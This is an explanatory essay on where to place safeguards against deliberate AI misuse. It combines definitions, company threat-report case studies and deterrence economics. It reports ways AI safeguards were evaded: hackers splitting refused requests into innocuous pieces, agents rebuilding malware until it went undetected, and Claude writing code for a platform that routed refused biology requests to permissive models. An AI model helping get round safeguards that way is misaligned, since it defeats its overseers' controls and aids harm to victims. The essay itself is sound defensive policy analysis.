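# Where to place safeguards against deliberate misuse of AI

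## What counts as deliberate misuse of AI, and why does the choice behind it matter?

Deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that a person, group or government chose to cause using an AI system. Examples include a swindler who has a chatbot write letters to pensioners and a ministry that uses face recognition against a persecuted minority. A *safeguard* is any technical or legal measure meant to make misuse less likely, less successful or less harmful. Some safeguards are part of the AI product, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer. Others do not involve AI, such as a chemical supplier's check on its customers, a bank's fraud desk or a criminal court. People use "misuse" for several different kinds of events, and where effort should go depends on which kind is meant.

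*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The definition excludes accidents and incompetence, so it covers a doctor who asks a chatbot for a dosage that will kill a patient, but not one who trusts a chatbot's wrong dosage.

"Harmful" is harder to define. Anderljung and Hazell concede that the word is value-laden, which makes misuse a political concept, and they try to keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. That works for fraud but less well for the actions of governments. They list the Chinese state's use of face recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghurs as misuse, but a government that does such things can call them ordinary policing, and no technical test will settle the disagreement.

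A definition can avoid the value judgement by relying on what the maker intended the system for. The European Union's AI Act refers to use that departs from a system's intended purpose, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the Act in sorting harms by whether the use matched the provider's stated purpose. This test is easier to apply, but it lets the provider decide what counts as misuse. If a company sells software for tracking dissidents and a ministry uses it to do that, the test does not count it as misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has a similar gap, since it limits misuse to harm "against the intent of the developer", and a developer can have bad intentions. Anyone who wants to count governments and AI companies among the possible misusers needs the definition based on intention, even though it includes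 a contested word.

Other writers use the term much more broadly. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) includes accidental misuse. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, counts any existential catastrophe that follows from human decisions about AI rather than from an AI acting against its operators, so wars and slow social decay both qualify. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found that people throughout the field use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

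### Models, weights and who holds them

The AI systems that matter most here are general-purpose ones, which can write text and computer code, make images and carry out tasks on a computer. Each is built around a *model*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. Each strength is a number called a *weight*, and anyone who has the complete set of weights and large enough computers can run the model.

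The public normally uses a model with other software around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. One such component can be a *classifier*, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones.

A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor traffic, refuse requests or close accounts. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them privately and train them further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of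 the image generator Stable Diffusion could do this by deleting a few lines of code. Their *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* adds that a developer cannot take back a release if serious harm follows. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to the Singapore document.

Nearly all these systems, hosted or open, are *dual use*, meaning that the same ability serves legitimate and harmful ends. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for new drugs and normally marks them down for toxicity, and reversed that setting by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers wanted to see what would happen, but a poisoner could have made the same change and got the same list. Making any of the poisons would still take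 ingredients and a laboratory.

### Harm that nobody chose

Many of the harms technology causes are unintended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which industry adopted for refrigerators and fire extinguishers before learning that they destroy the ozone layer. To separate harms like this from deliberate ones, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort society-wide harms from AI by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They arrange these questions in a decision tree, based on the fault trees used in safety engineering, so that every case falls on some branch.

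| Question about the AI's creators | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a unified group that is accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | The 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off US shares in minutes |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | A laboratory leak, or a surprisingly addictive free program |
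| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | A popular product that creates problems and partly solves them, for its own users only |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | Misinformation or mental illness as a side effect of seeking profit |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | AI built for terrorism |

Answering yes to every question leads to state weaponization, in which governments use AI to do harm in war, civil war or law enforcement. Criminal and state weaponization are the two branches that match Anderljung and Hazell's definition. Wilful indifference is similar, but an indifferent company could in principle stop the harm and keep its business, whereas a fraudster's income comes from the victim's loss.

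The tree's questions are about the people who create the AI, but most people who misuse AI did not create it. A gang that rents a chatbot, for example, is using a product whose makers meant no harm. Critch and Russell do deal with such cases when they discuss criminals (they imagine someone loading explosives onto a drone that runs delivery software), so a sensible fix is to apply the question about intention to the user as well as the maker. Outsiders cannot always tell what the intention was. The 2024 version of *The AI risk repository* found that published descriptions of risks often leave intent vague or omit it. Of the documents that discuss AI concentrating power, 35% presented this as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as something else.

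Criminals and states get separate branches because they call for different safeguards. Against criminals, Critch and Russell suggest scrambling a program's code so that nobody can cut out its safety check, although they admit that the rigorous methods for this are still too slow to use. Scrambling might also hold back a state that has no strong AI laboratories, but a state that can build its own AI has no need to remove the check from someone else's program. For those states, they suggest reducing the reasons for conflict, for instance with AI tools that help two governments find terms both can accept.

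Work that prevents accidents may not prevent misuse, and can even make it easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can follow its user's instructions perfectly while the user does harm with it. What the user can achieve depends on their skill, the model's ability and reliability, the tools and information available, and any restrictions in place. Making a model more accurate, for example, reduces one source of accidents but also makes the model more useful to someone planning a poisoning.

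### One fraud in three stages

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: someone acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond. They call these stages the *misuse chain*. Measures that act early in the chain are *upstream*, and those that act late are *downstream*. Suppose a gang wants a company's bookkeeper to pay a false invoice. It plans to use spear phishing, which means sending someone a message that is written specifically for them and seems to come from a person they trust.

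The gang needs several capabilities, and a language model supplies the writing at almost no cost. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gang must find the rest elsewhere, including the bookkeeper's name, some knowledge of the firm's suppliers, a convincing email address and a bank account to receive the money. A safeguard can act on any of these. The model's provider can check new customers against lists of known scammers, or investigate an account that produces such letters day after day. A bank can check who is opening the account. Judging a single letter is much harder, because a false payment reminder and an honest one may have identical wording.

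Once the gang sends the message, the task is to keep it from doing damage. The company's mail filter may catch it, perhaps using another language model. The bookkeeper may call the supplier before paying.

Police and courts can then respond by pursuing the gang, even if the trick failed, because the law commonly punishes attempts. Anderljung and Hazell note that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. Other rules shift the loss away from the victim. If the gang had used a stolen credit card in the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act would have let the cardholder dispute any charge above $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to pay for better security. Institutions can also change their procedures. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on its Medicaid health programme, and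 officials took them seriously until the student owned up. The US government's portal for public comments now has tests to keep out automated submissions.

The stages depend on one another. A provider's records of what its model wrote, and for whom, may not prevent a crime, but they can lead the police to the gang responsible a month later. Upstream measures also tend to hinder more honest users than downstream ones do, and any comparison has to take that into account.

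### What changes when someone decides to do harm

Denying people service, identifying them, dissuading them and imprisoning them are responses to someone who could have chosen otherwise, and none of them applies to a mechanical fault such as a cracked valve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how societies prevent severe deliberate harm by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and by making it undesirable, as when the prospect of prison deters most people. Capable AI could weaken both protections by putting expert knowledge in many more hands and helping offenders avoid detection, though it may help investigators as well. It could also let one person do work that used to take a group, which would remove the chance that an accomplice refuses, loses their nerve or goes to the police.

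How much a refusal or a threat achieves depends on who is making the choice. Three figures mark out most of the range.

The first is a lone person who wants to cause mass harm. This person has little money, no organisation and probably large gaps in skill, so refusing them any one thing they need may end the plan. A single successful attack could be catastrophic, and the threat of prison may do little to deter someone who expects to die in it.

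A fraud gang wants money, makes thousands of attempts, and can tolerate the failure of nearly all of them. Defenders can beat the gang by making the effort and risk of arrest outweigh the money the fraud brings in, without having to make fraud impossible.

The third figure is a state security service. It has trained staff, a budget and legal powers, and it may be able to order a company to cooperate or to build for itself what it cannot buy. The courts that would punish a gang may answer to the same government as the service.

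All three watch for obstacles and change their plans accordingly. Anderljung and Hazell compare this with speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are, and with tax authorities, which avoid describing exactly how they detect fraud. For the same reason, they favour keeping the details of some safeguards secret, and occasionally even their existence. But complete secrecy prevents deterrence, since a camera that no driver has heard of will catch speeders without slowing anyone down. For a safeguard to deter people, they need to know that someone is watching and what the penalty is, and only the method needs to stay secret.

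Because an opponent can adapt, security work also has no stopping point, unlike safety work. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) starts from the international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Engineers working to that standard can stop once the remaining risk is one that society accepts, at least until conditions change.

Suppose a classifier blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests. If harmful requests came at random, like faults, 1% would get through. But a determined person tries again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker should do better by learning from each refusal. Repeated attempts are also conspicuous, however, and if the provider notices and closes the account after ten, the chance falls to about 10%. That lower figure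 holds only while the provider can tell that the attempts come from one person. A gang with a stock of false identities can start again under a new one, and someone running an open-weight model at home can keep trying for as long as they like.

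## Who is misusing AI, and what do they want from it?

The best public evidence about real misusers comes from the companies whose models they use. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases cover hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Except for one distillation case, all of them involved Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

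Google's security researchers also publish a series, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. According to CyberInsider, the September edition (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated, tracking of known hackers, and activity Google detected on its own platforms. Google therefore sees some attacks from the victim's side, while Anthropic mostly sees the attacker's side. The November edition (2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from simple requests to teams of AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

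Some items on Anthropic's list fit Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse less well than others. People affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's own models. Anthropic argues that this kind of copying spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards. That may be true, but Alibaba seems to have wanted a better product, not to hurt anyone. Another case concerns a proposal for a Chinese naval system to intercept torpedoes, which the Chinese navy would presumably call ordinary defence work. Anthropic includes both cases because it prohibits both uses.

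### Four operations

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking hacker targeted European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. Anthropic calls this person a *hacktivist*, a hacker with a political cause. The aim was evidently to expose people connected with one political movement. Claude helped write the break-in tools and ran AI agents that surveyed the targets. The hacker also used Claude to build a search engine and fill it with tens of millions of records, some newly stolen and some from older leaks of health and justice data. The hacker then put the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could look up people connected with the movement by name.

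The hacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A person still had to choose the targets, collect the old leaks and write a program to find access keys that other Claude customers had exposed by mistake. An access key is a password that lets a customer's software use a model, and the provider bills the key's owner. The campaign ran for a month on other people's keys, which also made the hacker's requests look as if they came from the keys' owners. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but the stolen data was already out.

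In the fraud case, a Chinese app studio wanted money from people in the United States who were looking for a partner. It built more than 20 dating apps that charged users to keep exchanging messages, and it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.4 million in total, and had helped to build the apps. Another company's small model suggested replies for the studio's human staff, and an image model made the profile pictures.

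The studio needed staff because Claude could not appear on live video calls. It mixed in roughly one real person for every three invented personalities. The real people took the calls and followed customers on social media, so that customers with doubts would believe the invented personalities were real too. The studio also had to supply the payment system and get its apps past Apple's and Google's reviewers. Anthropic's ban removed the apps' main source of conversation. Anthropic did not control the apps, so it sent what it knew about them to Apple and Google, and it told the other AI companies about the use of their models.

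Other criminals steal from companies. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a similar case from Google's September findings, in which an attacker's AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

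The surveillance vendor wanted a product to sell. Anthropic attributes the activity to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or to someone working on its behalf, and thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf. Claude read social media posts in batches of about 25, estimated each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, and then wrote briefings in the formal Arabic used in government reports. It also wrote posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics, and the vendor was preparing more than 255 fake accounts.

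The vendor had to collect the posts and find the buyers itself. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, based on a leaked S2T brochure, described later stages that could follow, in which fake accounts join private chat groups and the members' phones are then compromised. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, during the pilot, and found no sign that anyone had used those stages on real targets. Of the four operations, this one was stopped earliest. A consultant in Mali got much further, using Claude to write a system that lets the state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. That system runs on local models, so a ban cannot shut it down.

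The state-linked case involves a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group wanted government and military secrets, especially from Ukraine, and drone technology. It planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations. It used AI to send deceptive emails, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and monitor for signs that security products had detected its malware. When they had, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

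People picked the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions. They also brought many tools, rented servers and used clever tactics, such as reaching travelling officials through the suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi. Before Anthropic disrupted the operation, the group had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and taken the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. When such a group loses access to Claude, it loses the labour Claude provided but keeps the stolen secrets and any tools it has already built.

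In each case AI supplied text, code and analysis, but the misuser also needed something harder to get. The influence campaigns show this best, because most of them failed to find an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone read them. The campaigns that reached many real people already had a state broadcaster. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

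### How the actors differ

The reports record what people did but only occasionally what they thought, so the entries in the table below on fear, and on the vendor's and the spies' money, are partly inference.

| | Lone hacktivist | Criminal groups | Surveillance vendor | State-linked spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can program; AI did work that once took a team | Uneven; some did not understand the systems they robbed | Professional developers | High, with a large set of custom tools |
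| Money | Needed little, because the AI was stolen | Pay staff and suppliers out of takings | Fees from customers | Presumably a state budget |
| Patience | A campaign of about a month | Hours for a data theft; constant chat for a dating fraud | Years of product development | Keep returning, and work to stay unnoticed |
| Fear of being caught | Hid the name, published the results | Varies; some were careless | Exposure and lost contracts, more than prison | Losing access to the victim, more than prison |
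| Ability to switch tools | Rotated stolen keys and used several models | Used several AI providers at once | Could probably buy or host another model | Rebuild tools automatically; can afford alternatives |

These groups used to differ more in skill than they do now. Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its technical sophistication, and that the main remaining difference is intent. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports much the same view from Google. One person breaking into 14 organisations is good evidence for Google's claim about reach.

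It is weaker evidence that the groups have become alike, because they want different things. The Russian spies spent several days taking apart a single drone system, and they tried to keep their access to mailboxes without the owners noticing. The hacktivist and the thieves wanted to take data and use it openly, so speed suited them even if it made them easier to detect. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' system, called exploit_agent, succeeded on its own but left conspicuous traces. A thief who will be gone in three hours can tolerate traces that would be unacceptable to a spy who hopes to read someone's mail for a year.

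How new that attack was depends on what "fully automated" means. Anthropic also describes agents that stole from several victims at once, for hours or days, with very little supervision. Even then, people chose the targets, reviewed what the agents brought back and turned it into money. These are the steps where the threat of punishment can still deter someone.

Many attackers steal access to AI, so money matters less than one might expect. A thief can sell a stolen access key or use it to work at the owner's expense, and the owner looks responsible for what the thief does. Google has also seen attackers steal access. In one break-in that SecurityBrief describes, the intruder turned on AI services in the victim's cloud account and requested a larger allowance of graphics chips. One Russian-speaking gang attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude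 model, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

Fear of being caught varies within each type, too. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate left the address of their own server exposed and sold stolen card details from a website whose name imitated that of the French national police. Iranian propaganda workers used foreign phone numbers and disguised connections to get around Anthropic's ban on users in Iran, but then told Claude which institutions they worked for. They made very little effort to stay anonymous, which makes sense if their employer is the government and the worst likely outcome is a closed account.

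None of Anthropic's case studies involves a lone person who wants to cause mass harm. The 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada showed that people who go on to kill use chatbots, but the biological cases in Anthropic's report all concern working scientists. Would-be mass killers are rare, so we can infer little about how many there are from their absence in a selection of a few dozen cases.

### The chikungunya application

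In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help writing a grant application for *gain-of-function* research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks, better at spreading and escaping the immune system.

Research like this can help people design vaccines and treatments for chikungunya, which has no licensed treatment, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. A scientist with either purpose could have submitted an identical application. Because chikungunya circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

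Anthropic looked further because the application suggested civilian researchers, but the work was to take place in a military research institute's laboratory. That is a reason to be suspicious, though armies also have ordinary medical reasons to study diseases that make soldiers ill.

The investigation traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and relied on a service that kept no record of their conversations. Its developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version that steered biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya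 research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

This evidence shows that the platform's developers meant to evade Anthropic's controls, but not what the scientists meant to do with the virus. A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to evade those controls to use Claude at all, even for vaccine research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.

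Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have given an honest but wrong answer if asked what the work was for, and an identity check would have confirmed that they were real scientists at real institutes.

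Outside biology, people who misuse AI often hide their purpose by controlling what the model sees. The instructions behind the dating apps read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that customers were paying under a false impression. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly harmful requests refused, but had more success after splitting the work into small pieces that looked like normal web development. Google has seen attackers pose as students or researchers. Anthropic remarks that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. A filter for open malice will therefore mostly catch the people least likely to succeed.

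At present, a company has to decide whether to approve the chikungunya application, and refusing it would do harm if the applicants wanted a vaccine. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls it uncomfortable that firms make value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. His objection is strongest in cases like this one, where more technical skill would not settle the question.

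### The limits of company threat reports

Anthropic chose the cases in its report and states that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The case counts therefore don't show how common each kind of misuse is. For example, nine influence campaigns and one main fraud case don't mean that propaganda is nine times as common as fraud. Routine misuse, which may well be most misuse, was unlikely to be included.

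The reports also don't say how many operations the companies missed, and that number can't be worked out from detected cases alone. A company that catches ten operations has missed about one if it detects nine in every ten, or about 990 if it detects one in a hundred, and its published list would look the same either way. The detected cases probably also overrepresent careless people, such as those who typed the name of their ministry into the chat.

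A report on detected cases can hardly include attempts that went undetected, so the disruptions it describes offer limited reassurance. "Disrupted" also covers very different outcomes, from the surveillance vendor caught during its pilot to the Malian system that is still in place. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel is most encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. His other conclusion, that some people will certainly try to misuse these models, is much safer because a few genuine cases are enough to support it.

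Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence campaign once the campaign goes live, and has to rely on outside research to learn what happened next. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may never appear in Anthropic's records. Google's work for victims fills some of these gaps, but only for break-ins that someone noticed and asked for help with.

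There is also no comparison group, because Anthropic cannot observe the same hacktivist working without Claude. It defines *uplift* as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is a plausible expert estimate. The uplift is less clear for ShinyHunters, whose members were stealing data on a large scale before they had agents to help them.

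Outsiders can verify some of what Anthropic says, although The National (2026) quotes a user of X who complained that nobody can. Microsoft had described the Russian group's method of attack through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, Forbidden Stories had written about S2T three years earlier, and outside investigators supplied the tip that exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The biological cases are harder to check because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the organisms. It has a fair reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could put them in danger.

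Both companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published, and its section on distillation accuses competitors. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside an advertisement for a Google security product. Statements that embarrass the company making them therefore deserve more trust. Anthropic's report has several, including the admission that Claude helped build the system for getting around its own refusals.

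## Does an obstacle stop a would-be attacker or send them elsewhere?

After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya application, its developers were back within days, and a competitor's model was taking the requests that Claude refused. The ban had cost them something, but not enough to make them stop. A simple formula from the economics of crime helps to work out how much is enough. A person attempts misuse when

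pB > c + qS

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B is what success is worth to the person, c is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught and S is the penalty. B, c and S have to be in the same unit, such as dollars.

The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), he assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker did not think they needed perfect knowledge or quick arithmetic for the theory to be useful.

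Suppose a fraud gang has a 20% chance of swindling someone out of $100,000. The attempt costs $5,000, the chance of getting caught is 2%, and the gang would pay $200,000 to avoid the punishment. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 100,000 − 5,000 − 0.02 × 200,000, or $11,000. A mail filter that halves the chance of success cuts the gain to $1,000. Doubling the chance of getting caught, or doubling the penalty, cuts it only to $7,000. Without the filter, the police would have to catch the gang 7.5% of the time, almost four times as often as now, to bring the expected gain down to zero.

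Punishment has so little effect here because this gang rarely faces it. If the police already caught 6% of such gangs, doubling that rate would hurt them more than halving their chance of success would. So the formula does not show that filters are generally better than police, and anyone using it needs at least rough numbers for each offender.

For an attacker who expects to die in the attack, qS hardly matters, because there will be nobody left to punish. An arrest beforehand matters only because it makes the plan fail, so it belongs in p. Defenders can therefore work on p, B and c. Defences against terrorism mostly target c and p. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes protective measures as attempts to raise the cost of an attack or reduce its likelihood of success. Defenders can also lower B, for instance by having treatments ready so that a released disease would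 kill fewer people.

Such an attacker may value success so highly that no realistic cut in p changes their mind. Halving p is still worth doing, because half of the attacks that would have succeeded now fail. Longer prison sentences don't stop attackers they fail to deter, except by keeping them in prison once they are caught. The cost of an attack can also stop someone it does not dissuade, because a person with $3,000 cannot mount a $5,000 attack.

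### Arrest and punishment

In the formula, doubling q has the same effect as doubling S, since only their product matters. A government could therefore spend less on police, catch few offenders and maintain deterrence with long prison terms. Becker noted that English-speaking countries did roughly this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also noted that judges and others commonly believe the chance of conviction deters people more than the size of the punishment. In his theory, this would be true if offenders enjoy risk, because a small chance of a severe penalty would then deter them less than a large chance of a mild one.

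The evidence mostly supports the judges. Nagin, in *Deterrence* (2017), which builds on his widely cited 2013 review, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more. People with two strikes had an arrest rate about 20% lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but ended up with a lesser conviction.
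- Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at the age of 18, when adult courts take over, and found none that they could distinguish from chance.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men did notice the change at that age. Their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less.
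- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who owed court fines. The threat of a short but almost certain spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, but that lengthening an already long one has little effect. The formula is consistent with this if S stands for how bad the penalty seems to the offender, since forty years may not seem twice as bad as twenty.

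Nagin's evidence that certainty deters comes mainly from policing. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. He thinks police deter people mainly by being present, as *sentinels*, and much less by tracking down offenders afterwards. But an officer nearby also makes a robbery more likely to fail, so patrols raise q and lower p together, and the experiments cannot show how much each contributes.

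Fraud may respond less to police patrols than robbery does. After the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud were less affected, presumably because fraudsters had never had to worry about patrols. Patrols are even less likely to reach a gang that works online from another country. If anyone guards against such a gang, it will probably be a company whose service the gang needs, such as a bank or the provider of a hosted model.

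Deterrence depends on the risk that offenders perceive. The National Academies in the United States point out that offenders often act on impulse and have only a rough idea of the penalties, and that their sense of the risk depends heavily on their own experience and situation. This seriously weakens the formula as an account of a drunken fight, but less so as an account of a dating fraud with staff, suppliers and an advertising budget, whose managers have to think about costs anyway.

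### Thieves and steering locks

Becker's would-be offender compares a crime with other uses of the same time, including other crimes. Suppose the fraud gang could use a second AI tool, perhaps a downloaded model that nobody monitors. It writes less convincing letters, so p is 15%, and it takes more work to set up, so c is $6,000. With everything else unchanged, the gang's expected gain is $5,000.

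Now the provider of the first tool adds a safeguard that halves the gang's chance of success with it. The gang can expect to gain only $1,000 if it stays with that tool, so it switches to another and expects $5,000. Shutting the gang out of the first tool completely would have the same result, because a safeguard on one tool can't push the expected gain below that of the best unguarded alternative. Criminologists call a blocked offender's move to another tool, target, place or method *displacement*. Even with displacement, the safeguard cuts the gang's success rate by a quarter.

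Car theft is a good test because two countries introduced the same device, the steering-column lock, in different ways. The lock stops the steering wheel from turning when the key is out. In Britain, manufacturers fitted it to all new cars from 1971, while older cars went without. *Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) compared thefts in London in 1969 and 1973. The sample for each year was the last 20 cars recorded as stolen at each of 23 police stations, where there were that many, and the last 20 recorded as taken without permission.

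Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the 1969 sample but only 5.1% of the 1973 sample, although their share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. The risk to a new car fell to about a third of what it had been, and the risk to an old car nearly doubled. New commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which had no steering column locks, made up a slightly larger share of thefts than before, so thieves had not simply lost interest in new vehicles. Webb, in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994), reports that national vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Car theft was increasing for other reasons too, and the study cannot show how much of the extra risk to old cars was displacement. But owners of new cars had clearly gained much more than the public as a whole.

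West Germany required the locks on every car, old or new, by the middle of 1962. Thefts of all motor vehicles there fell by 20% between 1960 and 1963. Mayhew and colleagues reported a 62% fall in car theft over the same period, which would contrast strikingly with Britain, but Webb explains that this figure is wrong because the 1960 count included motorcycles and the 1963 count did not. The change for cars alone in those years is unknown because the German police only began to count them separately in 1963. The theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles did keep falling through the 1970s.

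German thieves did have an alternative. The law exempted the slowest mopeds, and a thief could break a motorcycle's lock more easily than a car's, or lift the front wheel and push the machine away. By 1980 mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of stolen vehicles. Then Germany began to enforce helmet use, which made a thief without a helmet conspicuous, and motorcycle theft collapsed. Webb found no sign that the thieves went back to cars. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) suggest that stealing a car or a bicycle may not have had a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks to casually stealing a motorcycle.

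That explanation fits the formula well. People switch when the next option offers them nearly as much, and for a London joyrider who could not start a new Ford, an old one did. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that police get only limited benefit from protecting part of a class of property when equally attractive property is within easy reach. A sudden change may also work better than a gradual one. Webb mentions a theory that Germany's sudden change destroyed a culture of car theft among young people, while British teenagers could keep practising on old cars. The theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

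The locks also affected some thieves more than others. In Britain, the share of stolen cars that owners never got back rose from the 1970s. Webb takes this as a sign that casual borrowing had declined while professional theft and insurance fraud had grown. Electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key, later produced a similar pattern. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that crime fell most among adolescents, which would be expected if better security mainly puts off beginners. They also cite studies that found little or no displacement.

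### Hijackers and metal detectors

People who want to do serious harm are more like terrorists than joyriders. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) jointly analysed quarterly counts of different kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 to see whether a fall in one kind came with a rise in another. They also tested whether the counts shifted when governments introduced any of six policies.

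After airports installed metal detectors, there were fewer hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but more kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes Enders's result as a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other attacks that take similar planning. Displacement can also make matters worse. According to the NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from well-guarded buildings to attacking people, there may have been fewer incidents but there was more harm to people.

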